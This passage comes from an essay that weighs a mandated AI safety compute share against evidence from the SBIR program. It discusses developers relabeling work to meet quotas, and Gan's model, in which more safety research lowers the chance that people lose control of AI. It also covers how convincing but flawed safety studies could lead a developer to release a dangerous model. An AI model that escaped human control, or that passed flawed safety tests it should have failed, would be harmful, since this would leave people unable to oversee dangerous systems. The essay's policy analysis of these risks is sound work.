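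The objection is right that SBIR can't show whether 25 percent is too much, or what fraction of a developer's reported safety work would be new. All of these programs offer public money to people who want it, while a safety share would compel private companies that may not want to comply. A law that already requires private companies to spend a minimum share on some public purpose would be a better basis for predicting how AI developers would respond.

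The predictions about incentives deserve more confidence because they assume only ordinary motives. People who must meet a percentage, whether at NASA or an AI company, have a reason to count doubtful cases toward it, and people who win money by writing proposals have a reason to write more of them. Howell concludes in the NBER summary that program design appears to matter more than the amount of funding. Proposals for a safety share are usually known by their percentages, but the percentage may matter less than how the requirement is designed.

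The AI evidence is thinner than the SBIR evidence. *TASTE* relies on ten researchers, and Chen and colleagues mostly studied small models with well-known faults. Both date from August 2026, and newer models could overturn their results much sooner than anything is likely to overturn the findings from four decades of SBIR data.

### Whether flawed safety research is better than none

If SBIR ended, its money could still fund research. Senator Ernst would rather end the program and return its money to the agencies' main research accounts than renew it unchanged, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SBIR Contracts, On Hold During Shutdown, Face Long-Term Risk*. Supporters of a safety share could accept every criticism of SBIR and still argue that a mixed program is better than no reserved research, but SBIR should be compared with what other researchers would do with the same money. Nobody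 has shown whether they would do more with it.

The objection is stronger for AI safety, since developers might otherwise put the computing power to a worse use. If they would have used it for capability research, even useless safety work would slow the development of more powerful models. Someone who thinks that development is dangerously fast would count the slowdown as a success. Most of the six premises would hardly matter to that person, but the one about relabeling would, because capability research done under a safety label would undo the slowdown.

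If the computing power comes from customers instead, AI development doesn't slow down, so any benefit has to come from the research itself. Even so, a badly enforced minimum might achieve a lot. In Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent increases learning by 62 percent. If half of the extra 20 points were really other work, learning would still rise by 37 percent, because the first few points add the most. In his main scenario, the chance that people lose control of AI starts at 75 percent, and extra safety research using computing power taken from customers lowers it to 51 percent.

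But Gan assumes that safety research only ever makes AI less dangerous. In his model, some research may be uninformative, but none of it is misleading. Bowkis and colleagues describe how convincing but mistaken studies could persuade a developer that a dangerous model is safe to use. If the Navy pays for a corrosion sensor and never uses it, it only wastes money, whereas a developer that relies on a flawed safety test may release a model it would otherwise have held back.
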